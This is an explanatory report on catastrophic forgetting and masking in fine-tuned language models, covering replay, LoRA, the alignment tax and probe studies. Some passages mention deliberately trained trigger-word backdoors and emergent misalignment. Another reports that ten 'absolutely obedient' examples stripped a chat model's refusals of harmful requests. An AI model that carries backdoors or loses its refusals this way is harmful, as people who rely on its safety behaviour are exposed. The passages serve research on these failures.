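# Does teaching a large model a new behaviour add to its abilities or displace them?

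## What does it mean to add a behaviour to a model?

Developers first train a large language model on a lot of text, which gives it a broad range of abilities. They then add a behaviour by training it further, for example to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, call a calculator or draft contracts. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that further training can badly damage the abilities a network already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Experiments have given conflicting results about how far this happens in today's large models, and about whether the old abilities are gone or still there but unused.

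Developers care whether new behaviours displace old abilities because they add many behaviours to the same model. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, note that users expect mathematics, computer tools and images from a single model, and that starting afresh for each new skill costs too much. A single request can also require both an old ability and a new one. In the experiments of *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), further training raised a model's accuracy from 40.6% to 65.0% on mathematics problems that came with a formatting rule, such as writing only in lowercase, but the trained model failed to follow the rule. To prevent such losses, the team behind Jupiter-N mixed in chat and reasoning text from the unmodified parent model, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026).

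Safety researchers deliberately train odd behaviours into models, such as producing a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger word, to learn how such behaviours arise and whether later training removes them. If adding the behaviour also damages the model's other abilities, their findings may not apply to an intact model.

### How a language model stores what it knows

A language model works on *tokens*, short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Most of the computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers. The numbers in those tables are the *weights*, and a large model has billions of them.

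For a language model, knowing that Paris is the capital of France means having weights that make "Paris" probable after "The capital of France is". Many of the same weights also help to compute what follows every other sentence, so the model has no separate store of facts.

*Pretraining* sets the model's weights, which start as random numbers. For each passage of text, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. After training on a vast body of text, the model can write grammatically, recall facts and reason with some skill.

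*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the same procedure on example answers written in advance. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, training raises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the log probability of each answer token given everything before it. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. SFT can therefore move a model towards text it would almost never have produced, while RL mostly changes the relative probabilities of answers it already gives occasionally. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the usual steps after pretraining, along with training on ranked pairs of better and worse answers.

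### Why an update for one task changes the rest

A model with two weights can show how learning a new behaviour disrupts an old one. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. With both weights at 0.5, it correctly answers 1 to the input (1, 1), which is the old task. It is then trained to answer 1.5 to the input (1, 0), where it currently gives 0.5. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so only the first weight changes, rising to 1.5. The model now answers the new input correctly, but it answers 2 instead of 1 to the old input.

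The new training did not involve the old task, but both inputs used the first weight. If the new input had been (1, −1), training could have set any answer to it without changing the old answer, because the two inputs would not overlap, meaning that the products of their matching entries would add up to zero. In a real network, what matters is how much the internal representations overlap.

The weights (1.5, −0.5) would have given the right answer to both tasks, so the tiny model had enough capacity for both. Training missed those weights only because it did not include the old task. *Replay* includes the old task by mixing old data, or text generated by the model itself, into the new training data.

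Researchers need a measure of how far an update has moved a model's outputs, and the usual one is *KL divergence*. For two possible outcomes, with old probabilities p₁ and p₂ and new ones q₁ and q₂, it is

KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂).

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1 before training, and gives each 0.5 afterwards. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If the new probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, it would be about 0.04, and if they were unchanged, it would be zero. Swapping the old and new probabilities in the first case changes the divergence to 0.51. For a real model, the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and is averaged over positions in some body of text.

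It matters a great deal which data is used to measure the change in a model's outputs. Marek and colleagues treat forgetting as a change in outputs on old data, and they limit it by penalising KL divergence on that data. *RL's Razor* (2025) measures KL divergence on the new task instead. In small image classifiers, training steps that caused larger KL shifts on the new task tended to point in directions that hurt performance on the old one. Neither measurement separates harm from improvement, because a wrong answer that becomes right also adds to the divergence, so one still has to count right and wrong answers.

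Many experiments leave the original weights alone. *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes them and trains a small addition. If W is a frozen table of weights with h rows and d columns, the model uses

W' = W + AB,

where A has h rows and r columns, B has r rows and d columns, and the rank r is much smaller than h or d. (The notation follows *S-LoRA* (2023), a system for running thousands of these additions at once.) For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536. One of the two small tables starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and subtracting AB afterwards restores it.

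LoRA can still cause forgetting, because while AB is attached it contributes to the output for every input, related to the new task or not. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), a rank-8 addition taught Google's Gemma to plan with a set of tools, but Gemma's score on 100 unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 84% to 69%.

### From addition tables to pretrained models

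McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one until it knew them thoroughly, and then on 17 sums that include a two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials of the second. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of the first set right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually, which is why the network's loss seemed to call for the word "catastrophic". In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in other small networks.

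Newer designs still have this problem. Marek and colleagues taught a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, then to add modulo 1000. The model had only 2 million weights. Its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next, unless training included examples of the earlier tasks that the model had generated itself.

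Early evidence, though, suggested that the result depends on what a network has already learned. French's workshop summary *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* reports work by Hetherington in which interference almost disappeared once a network had trained on a large body of similar items. Prior knowledge led the network to represent new items with less overlap. A pretrained language model looks like a much larger version of that network, which is the main reason researchers reopened the question.

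Some studies have found that pretrained models can learn new tasks while forgetting little. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) tested mostly image classifiers. A pretrained model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% accuracy on one task while learning another, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Size did not clearly help networks that had not been pretrained. In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2022), a language model learned eight new tasks in sequence and kept nearly all of its earlier performance when training replayed 1% of the old data. Without replay, it forgot catastrophically. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in robot-control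 models built on pretrained networks. One such model's success on earlier tasks dropped by about 70 points on average without replay and did not drop with it.

Model size alone has less support as an explanation. In *RL's Razor*, larger language models started from a higher level, but learning a new science task by SFT caused the same kind of loss in them as in small ones. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in seven models of up to 80 billion weights. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) suggests part of the reason these results conflict with studies that favoured size. Those studies mostly trained one classification task after another, so the form of the answer hardly changed, and a model that had become stuck in that form would still have passed.

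### What can happen to the old abilities

A general assistant can write letters, answer trivia questions and solve sums. Its developers might then train it on pairs of sentences, where the only permitted replies are "True" if the second sentence follows from the first and "False" if it does not.

They hope for *clean addition*, in which the assistant handles sentence pairs in the new way and everything else as before. Showing this requires testing the model on a broad set of unrelated questions before and after training and getting the same results. Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-weight model on legal data and saw no loss on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a nearly clean case, in which the open model Qwen3-8B learned a specialist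 programming language and lost between 0.6 and 2.6 points on three general benchmarks. This result is weaker evidence for LoRA-style training than it may seem, given what the same kind of training did to Gemma.

Wang and colleagues ran almost exactly the True/False experiment on a model with 13 billion weights, and the new behaviour spread to other tasks. After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's replies to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its replies to requests for a German translation were too. To see why this happened so fast, they shuffled the labels in the training data, which kept the format but made the labels meaningless. At the start of training, the weight changes computed from the shuffled data pointed in nearly the same direction as those from the real data. The model was learning the format first, because the format is the one thing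 all the examples share.

If a model learns a new behaviour and then gets trivia questions wrong that it used to get right, that is *forgetting*, whatever the cause. The forgetting is *displacement* if training has overwritten the old knowledge in the weights the model now uses. It is *masking* if the knowledge is still there but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. The wrong answers look the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to question the model in a way that avoids triggering the new behaviour. One way is to list possible answers and compare the probabilities the model gives them.

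Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, tested three small assistants after training them on short factual answers. Before the training, one of them wrote 155 words when asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote. Afterwards it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." Scores on tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that they scored from the option probabilities, fell by only 0.4. This is good evidence that the factual knowledge was masked rather than lost. It is weaker evidence about coding or long calculations, because they tested those only through written answers.

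Another test is to measure how long a network takes to relearn its old associations, as Hetherington and Seidenberg did in work that French describes. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often recovered very quickly, though later work found deeper losses. With a large pretrained model, fast relearning alone proves little, because the model may learn almost anything quickly. A fair test compares it with a similar model that never had the ability.

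*Spread* is a change in behaviour on inputs unlike the new training data. Answering "True" to a trivia question is both spread and forgetting, but spread can also occur without any loss of correct answers. For example, the assistant might keep all its facts but start writing curt letters. Detecting spread therefore requires checking the tone and intent of replies to prompts unlike the training data, as well as their accuracy. The most alarming form is emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes a model broadly harmful.

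New training can also improve a model's answers on other tasks. This is called *backward transfer*, and it occurs when the model correctly answers questions outside the new training that it previously got wrong. Wang and colleagues found it once they had kept the True/False format out of the model's own weights. They first trained a few extra input vectors, which absorbed the habit of answering "True" or "False", then trained the model with those vectors attached, and finally removed the vectors. In their example, the models were asked to summarise a news item about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix. The original model wrote that he had won the British one, and the ordinarily trained model replied "True". The model trained in two stages named the Italian race correctly, although its training had contained no summaries.

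An average score can hide gains and losses that occur together. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, the Gemma model's score on the 100 unrelated questions fell from 84 to 67 when it received a larger addition, of rank 32. The model got 21 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

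## How much general ability do models lose in further training?

Gemma's 21 losses and 4 gains came from testing one small model on 100 questions. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted losses and gains the same way for nearly 30 cases of further training, using models that companies and research groups had already released. They compared each model with the one it started from on 12 public benchmarks, covering areas such as factual knowledge, logic, mathematics, language and common sense.

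### Counting lost and gained answers

In an average score, a newly learned answer cancels out a forgotten one. Harmon and colleagues argue that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so they track each question separately. Forgetting (F) is the share of all questions that the model got right before further training and wrong afterwards, and backward transfer (BT) is the share that went from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is therefore BT minus F.

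On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. If a model picks at random between two options, and then does so again, about a quarter of its answers will go from right to wrong although it never knew any of them. To estimate the luck, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right, so a model with accuracy a owes a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of its answers to lucky guesses. A lucky answer that later turns wrong is not real forgetting. They put the share of such cases at

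F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

and subtract it from F. The matching formula for gains always gives the same number, which they subtract from BT. If either result is negative, they set it to zero.

For example, a model might get 80% of 1,000 four-option questions right before training and 70% after, losing 150 correct answers and gaining 50. Raw forgetting, the share lost, is then 15%, and raw backward transfer, the share gained, is 5%. Some of these changes are due to luck. The model got 200 questions wrong before training, so it probably guessed about 67 others correctly. At its new error rate of 30%, it should miss about 67 × 0.3 = 20 of those, which accounts for 2 points of the losses. Luck accounts for 2 points of the gains too. Corrected forgetting is therefore 13 points and corrected backward transfer is 3, while the average score would show only a 10-point fall.

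The same reasoning also limits how much the model can forget. If 67 of the 800 right answers were guesses, the model knew the other 733, so it can forget the answers to at most 73.3% of all the questions.

The correction is probably too small, because it assumes that questions the model guessed at the first time are no more likely than others to be wrong the second time. Suppose a model does not change, knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the rest at random both times. About 5% of its answers will go from right to wrong, and the correction removes only 1.3 points of that. Real models guess more consistently than this. INTELLECT-2, a released model with 32 billion weights, gives an idea of how much noise is left. Harmon and colleagues suspect that it barely changed in its further training, yet it shows 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 of backward transfer. Differences of a point or two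 therefore mean little, and the noise is probably larger in weaker models, which guess more.

### What released models lost

Most of the models lost between 5 and 11 points to forgetting, and many gained as much or more. The table gives corrected figures for models of 7 or 8 billion weights, averaged over all kinds of question.

| Further training | Model | Forgotten | Gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
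| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 | −1.4 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9 | 6.3 | −6.6 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 | +2.8 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 | +0.6 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama | 9.3 | 15.4 | +6.1 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | +1.4 |
| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 9.7 | +1.3 |
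| Reasoning, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2 | 28.8 | 4.2 | −24.6 |

Qwen2.5-Coder's average fell by little more than a point, yet about one answer in thirteen went from right to wrong.

Instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to respond to plain requests, produced its largest gains in mathematics, about 19 points in both models in the table. Training on written-out reasoning produced larger gains still, with R1-Distill-Llama gaining 35 points in mathematics and losing 3.3. Harmon and colleagues doubt that these models learned much new mathematics at this stage. Tuned models can use what they know without the carefully built prompt that a base model, which has only been pretrained, often needs. The test conditions also differed, since only the base models saw worked examples in the prompt.

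Most of the models that lost heavily had been trained on a lot of data from one field. OpenMath2 lost 17.1 points even on mathematics questions, which suggests that much of the loss came from how it answered. Harmon and colleagues saw this directly in the code-reasoning models. Some failed to answer with a letter when the options were numbers, and others put the answer inside Python code. A scoring program counts both as wrong, whether or not the model still has the knowledge.

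When tasks were grouped by kind of knowledge, the largest losses were in "culture" and "knowledge". Llama 3.1 lost 25.3 points on culture and 20.6 on knowledge during instruction tuning, but only 7.6 on the liberal arts and 5.9 on science and technology. The culture group contains just two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films, so this result does not show that models forget culture first. The knowledge group includes counting objects and understanding short passages, while history, law and geography fall under the liberal arts, where losses were modest.

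Because the released models had lost some general ability, Harmon and colleagues tried to repair them with model merging, which takes little compute and averages a model's weights from before and after training. It did not work reliably. Merging OpenThinker-7B with its parent gave a model slightly better than the parent. Merging OpenThinker3 the same way produced a model that repeated words and phrases, often without reaching an answer, and showed between 26 and 34 points of forgetting. One possible reason is that they merged only two models at a time, whereas earlier successes often merged eight or more. Another is that the weights had moved too far apart. Thede and colleagues merged more successfully in *CapTrack*, but the more of the old model they kept, the less of the new legal skill remained. Shrinking a LoRA addition had the same drawback.

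### Losses beyond right and wrong answers

A model that kept all its facts but began to write curt letters would pass these 12 benchmarks. Thede and colleagues built CapTrack to catch such changes. It draws on 28 existing benchmarks and makes 52 measurements, covering what a model can do with a good prompt, what it does by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. Some tests reword or translate familiar questions. Others require an answer in a strict data format, check whether the model still follows an earlier instruction in its second reply, or cut the question off the end of a prompt.

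Researchers trained seven assistants, with 4 to 80 billion weights, for a single pass over legal or medical data. They trained one version of each model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 60,000 example answers, and another by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) on 126,000 ranked pairs of answers. DPO makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. SFT reduced general ability far more than DPO did. In a comparison with matched data and settings, scores fell by an average of 12.7% after SFT and 2.7% after DPO.

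The largest changes after SFT on legal data were in the models' habits. Each figure is a percentage of the original model's score.

| Measurement | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |
| Share of the key points covered | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |

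Ability in other languages also fell, by up to 29.4% in Llama models, and Llama's consistency over several turns fell by 16.6%. Knowledge and basic skills fell less, by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly in mathematics and code. All the models understood supplied passages nearly as well as before. Qwen was stable on most measurements, so the choice of model family looks at least as important as that of training data.

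Thede and colleagues call all of this forgetting, but some of it is better described as the trained behaviour spreading to other tasks. Shorter answers, for example, can still be correct, and a law firm might prefer them. The most dramatic fall, 54.9%, was in how often Gemma attempted requests with the question missing. It refused more of them, which may be quite sensible. The falls in coverage, in performance in other languages and in consistency are harder to excuse, because they give users less of what they asked for.

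### Why narrow experiments find larger losses

Research on forgetting often reports much worse results than these. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on five tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining statements and writing headlines. They used 100,000 examples, went through the data three times and included no examples from earlier tasks. The original LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing (25%).

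*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) compares learning tasks one after another, where each task could overwrite the one before, with learning them all together. SFT in sequence lowered a model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.5% to 30.6%, a loss of 16.9 points. SFT on all the tasks at once still lowered it by 14.3 points, so learning the tasks in sequence explains only a small part of the loss.

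Training on a single narrow task can do as much harm. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), models lost 30 to 40 points of earlier ability after five passes of ordinary SFT over a science dataset. They moved steadily further from the original model as training continued, whether they saw 45,000 different examples or the same 9,000 five times. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a similar average loss of 33.2 points in general ability.

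Commercial training differs from these experiments in several ways. Developers of general assistants train on many kinds of request together, so no single form of answer suits all the examples. Researchers who study forgetting often choose a narrow task and train on it long enough to see an effect. Released models are also a selected group, because a developer who sees scores collapse on standard benchmarks can change the training or drop the model. The released models that had trained on large amounts of code or mathematics lost 15 to 29 points, which is much closer to the laboratory results. This supports the view that the data matters more than whether a company or a university did the training.

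The breadth of the training data cannot fully explain these losses, though. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data with a general instruction dataset of the same size, some abilities held up better and others worse, with no overall advantage. Removing the general half of their legal mixture also had mixed effects. And in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), training on a very narrow task did no measurable harm. Qwen3-8B learned from 42,000 examples to classify cyber-security requests with a one-token answer. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 59.5% before training and 59.6% after, and its instruction-following score did not change. This seems to be the same kind of training that made Wang and colleagues' model answer "True" to trivia questions.

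One likely reason for the difference is how clearly the prompt asks for the new behaviour. If the prompt spells out the required form, a model that already follows instructions has little to change. In a related test, Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, trained a small Qwen model to translate between some languages and then asked it to translate into languages outside the training. The quality score rose slightly, from 64.0 to 65.3, when an ordinary sentence named the target language, but fell to 60.9 when a special code named it instead. Evidence on whether earlier instruction tuning reduces the loss is mixed. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA lost about half as much knowledge as the original, but an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM lost more than plain BLOOM.

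### Do larger models forget less?

Luo and colleagues found that larger models forgot more. Averaged over the five tasks, the MMLU score fell by 9.5% of its starting value for a model with 1.1 billion weights. The fall grew steadily with model size, reaching 18.4% for a model with 7.1 billion.

Judging by the study's own scores, the larger models may have lost more simply because they had more to lose. The small model began at 27.2%, barely above guessing, and the large one at 33.1%. By the ceiling formula of Harmon and colleagues, the small model could answer about 3% of the questions without guessing and the large one about 11%. After the fifth task, all four sizes scored between 23.8% and 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so every model had lost nearly all the ability the test could detect.

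Accounting for the ceiling also changes the results for released models. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights forgot 8.5, 8.2, 8.0 and 6.7 points in instruction tuning, which shows little trend. As a share of what each model knew beforehand, the loss fell from 17% to 9%. In continued pretraining on code, the points lost rose and then fell with size, but the share lost fell steadily, from 13% to 9%. Leftover guessing probably explains some of the fall in both shares, because it inflates forgetting most in the small models. Larger models also gained less from instruction tuning, 8.2 points at 32 billion weights against 10.5 at 3 billion.

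Size has to be weighed against the amount of new data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on text from 12 sources. They measured forgetting as the rise in *loss* on the original pretraining text, where a higher loss means worse predictions of the next token. The rise closely followed

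rise = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E,

where D is the number of different tokens in the new data, N is the number of weights and p is the fraction of original text mixed into the training. The other letters are constants fitted for each source. For computer code from GitHub, α is 0.61, β is 0.33 and B is 1,512. Ten times as much new data roughly doubles the main term, and ten times as many weights cuts it to a quarter. Replay is remarkably cheap by this formula. Setting p to 1% multiplies N by about 16, so a little old text protects a model as much as making it 16 times larger.

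Liu and Niehues found the same pattern in translation, with models of up to 8 billion weights. Training on 12,000 sentences per language pair changed little. With 120,000, translation into languages not included in the training began to get worse, and with 1.2 million the forgetting was severe. Larger models forgot less at each data size, but LoRA did not clearly reduce forgetting.

A large model that seems to resist forgetting may therefore have been trained on too little new data to show damage. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) argues this about Pythia, a family of open research models. In models with 6.9 or 12 billion weights, forgetting raised the loss by only about 0.1 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about a tenth. With more training tokens, large models forgot too. For comparison, the loss of a Pythia model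 with 410 million weights rose by 1.27 nats after training on 400 million tokens of code, which cuts the typical probability to 28% of its earlier value.

Studies can also differ in whether "more parameters" means a larger model or more parameters adjusted in training. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that forgetting grows with the number of parameters adjusted and the number of training steps. That result concerns the size of a LoRA addition to one model, so it does not conflict with the evidence that larger models forget less.

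*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on LIMO, a small reasoning dataset, lowered scores in nearly every subject of MMLU-Pro for models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Engineering scores fell by 9.8% in one model and 12% in another. Harmon and colleagues tested a LIMO model with 32 billion weights, which lost 2.3 points and gained 7.2 in science and technology. The tests and training settings differed, so model size is only one possible cause of the difference in results.

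Larger models usually lose a smaller share of what they knew when the amount of new data is fixed and moderate. Enough narrow training seems to remove this advantage, since *Towards Continual Learning* reports losses of 30 to 40 points across model sizes. In the seven models Thede and colleagues studied, the only clear effect of size was that small models became worse at citing the right source. All of these are open models with at most 80 billion weights, so the evidence does not cover the largest commercial systems.

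### The alignment tax

Developers also train models to be safe and to give answers that people prefer, and any general ability the models lose as a result is called the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to image classifiers, which became more accurate on deliberately misleading images after being trained on them, but less accurate on ordinary ones. The survey credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the tax in language models, which found that RL from human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions.

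*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the average score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the average afterwards. Because it compares averages, this measure can hide losses. It also doesn't capture whether replies to harmless requests become less helpful, which users notice. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures that loss of helpfulness by comparing the safety-trained model's replies in each language with those of a version without safety training. Without this comparison, a model that was always poor at a language would seem to have a high tax in it.

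Recent measurements range from almost no loss to a serious one. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on human judgements of which of two replies is more helpful. Its alignment score rose from 61.6 to 65.4, while its average on five general tests fell from 76.9 to 71.5. The loss was smaller for knowledge (2.6 points on MMLU) than for school mathematics (8.6) or following instructions (9.9). Training on a random selection of the data kept 3.2 of the 3.8 points of alignment gain and cut the average loss from 5.4 points to 2.1. At least in this case, much of the loss came from training on more data than most of the improvement required.

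The same method can also lower one model's scores far more than another's. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an add-on whose strength users can adjust. Turning it from zero to its strong setting cut Qwen2.5-7B's score in school mathematics from 82.2 to 65.5, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 57.0 to 54.7. Both models' MMLU scores changed by about two points or less. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, both models improved, by 4.7 and 6.8 points.

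Researchers disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. The survey on trustworthiness includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax, and cites work by Huang and colleagues in which a reasoning model lost more general ability the safer it became. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, points out that studies of the tax measure different things, and concludes that they do not justify assuming a loss. This conclusion fits the numbers better, given how much the loss varies with the model and the amount of data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports another case, in which adding text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data had only a marginal effect on general ability. It also argues that small differences matter in practice, because developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that reduces general ability only slightly.

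Models can also lose safety behaviour in further training. Thede and colleagues used DPO to train models on legal data, which was not meant to change their safety behaviour. Afterwards, the Llama models scored 7.1% lower on refusing unsafe requests, and the Qwen models scored 1.1% lower.

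## Is a lost ability erased or only hidden?

A chat model can lose its safety behaviour completely and regain it with very little training. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient assistant. Its score for refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests, each with a refusal written by the original model, and the score rose to about 99%.

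Safety training often uses more than 100,000 examples, and it seems unlikely that ten could erase or rebuild what those taught. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the behaviour had stayed in the model all along. But refusing is easy to learn, and ten examples might also teach it to a model without safety training. Much of the evidence that abilities survive further training comes from quick recoveries like this one, so it matters how much of the recovery is new learning.

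### The wrapper account

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues made an early case that fine-tuning mostly leaves old abilities in place. They argued that it adds a *wrapper*, a small change on top of an existing ability that makes the ability seem altered or absent.

Nobody knows exactly which abilities a commercial model has, so they mainly studied small transformers with simple, known tasks. They trained one model to count letters, including a's, in strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it to count only b's. In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. A model that could already count a's could therefore give the right answer by adding one to that count, and this extra step would be the wrapper.

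Models that had hardly practised counting b's in pretraining relied on this shortcut, and they soon stopped counting a's correctly. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons, chosen to help the old task, restored the old ability and weakened the new one. Jain and colleagues also trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activations, and found that the probe could still recover the number of a's. These results were clearest with gentle fine-tuning, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) one hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probe became less accurate in the models with little practice on b.

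Retraining gave a more mixed result. Models that had a fair amount of practice counting b's could count a's again within 100 to 1,000 steps, but those with hardly any practice needed about 3,000. A model that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps to learn a's, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The models with little practice on b therefore needed about a third fewer steps than the model that had never counted a's. This is evidence that some of the ability survived, but it doesn't show that all of it did.

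Jain and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, with models that write short children's stories. They taught some models to write plot twists, trained them to stop, and then retrained them to write twists again. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for the method that suppressed twists most and for a model that had never learned them.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
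|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never learned twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Before retraining, these models could not be told apart by their stories. The difference appeared early in retraining and was gone by 3,000 steps, so a test run only at the end would have missed it. The percentages are rough, though, because they are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. If so, the gap between 56% and 31% is four stories. The loss is firmer evidence, because in the models that had once written twists it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

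Probes gave a similar result in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), where researchers trained models on random labels to remove a skill. A probe could still do the task from the models' activations about as well as before. This doesn't prove that the skill survived, because a probe learns from labelled examples and may be working out the answer from more general information. Jain and colleagues count an ability as present if a linear probe can read the right answer at some layer. By that definition, an ability can survive even if no prompt can bring it out.

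### A wrong guess about the task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed an explanation of how abilities become hidden, in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. A prompt rarely spells out everything the user wants, so the answer depends on which task the model takes it to be. In symbols,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task),

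where the sum runs over the tasks the prompt might be setting. In this account, fine-tuning makes the new task seem more likely, even for prompts that have nothing to do with it, and may barely change how well the model does each task.

The assistant that answered "True" to trivia questions shows how large the effect could be. Suppose it originally treats 95% of trivia questions as trivia and answers 80% of those correctly, for an overall accuracy of 76%. If fine-tuning cuts the 95% to 5%, overall accuracy falls to 4%, although the model is still right on 80% of the questions it treats as trivia.

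Kotha and colleagues tested whether lost abilities are only hidden by rewording prompts so that they required the same ability but looked less like the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning data is mostly in English, so they translated the prompts into other languages, and some of the lost abilities returned. This is strong evidence that those abilities were only hidden, because translating a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. But a translated prompt that fails doesn't show that the ability was erased, because the model may simply be worse in that language.

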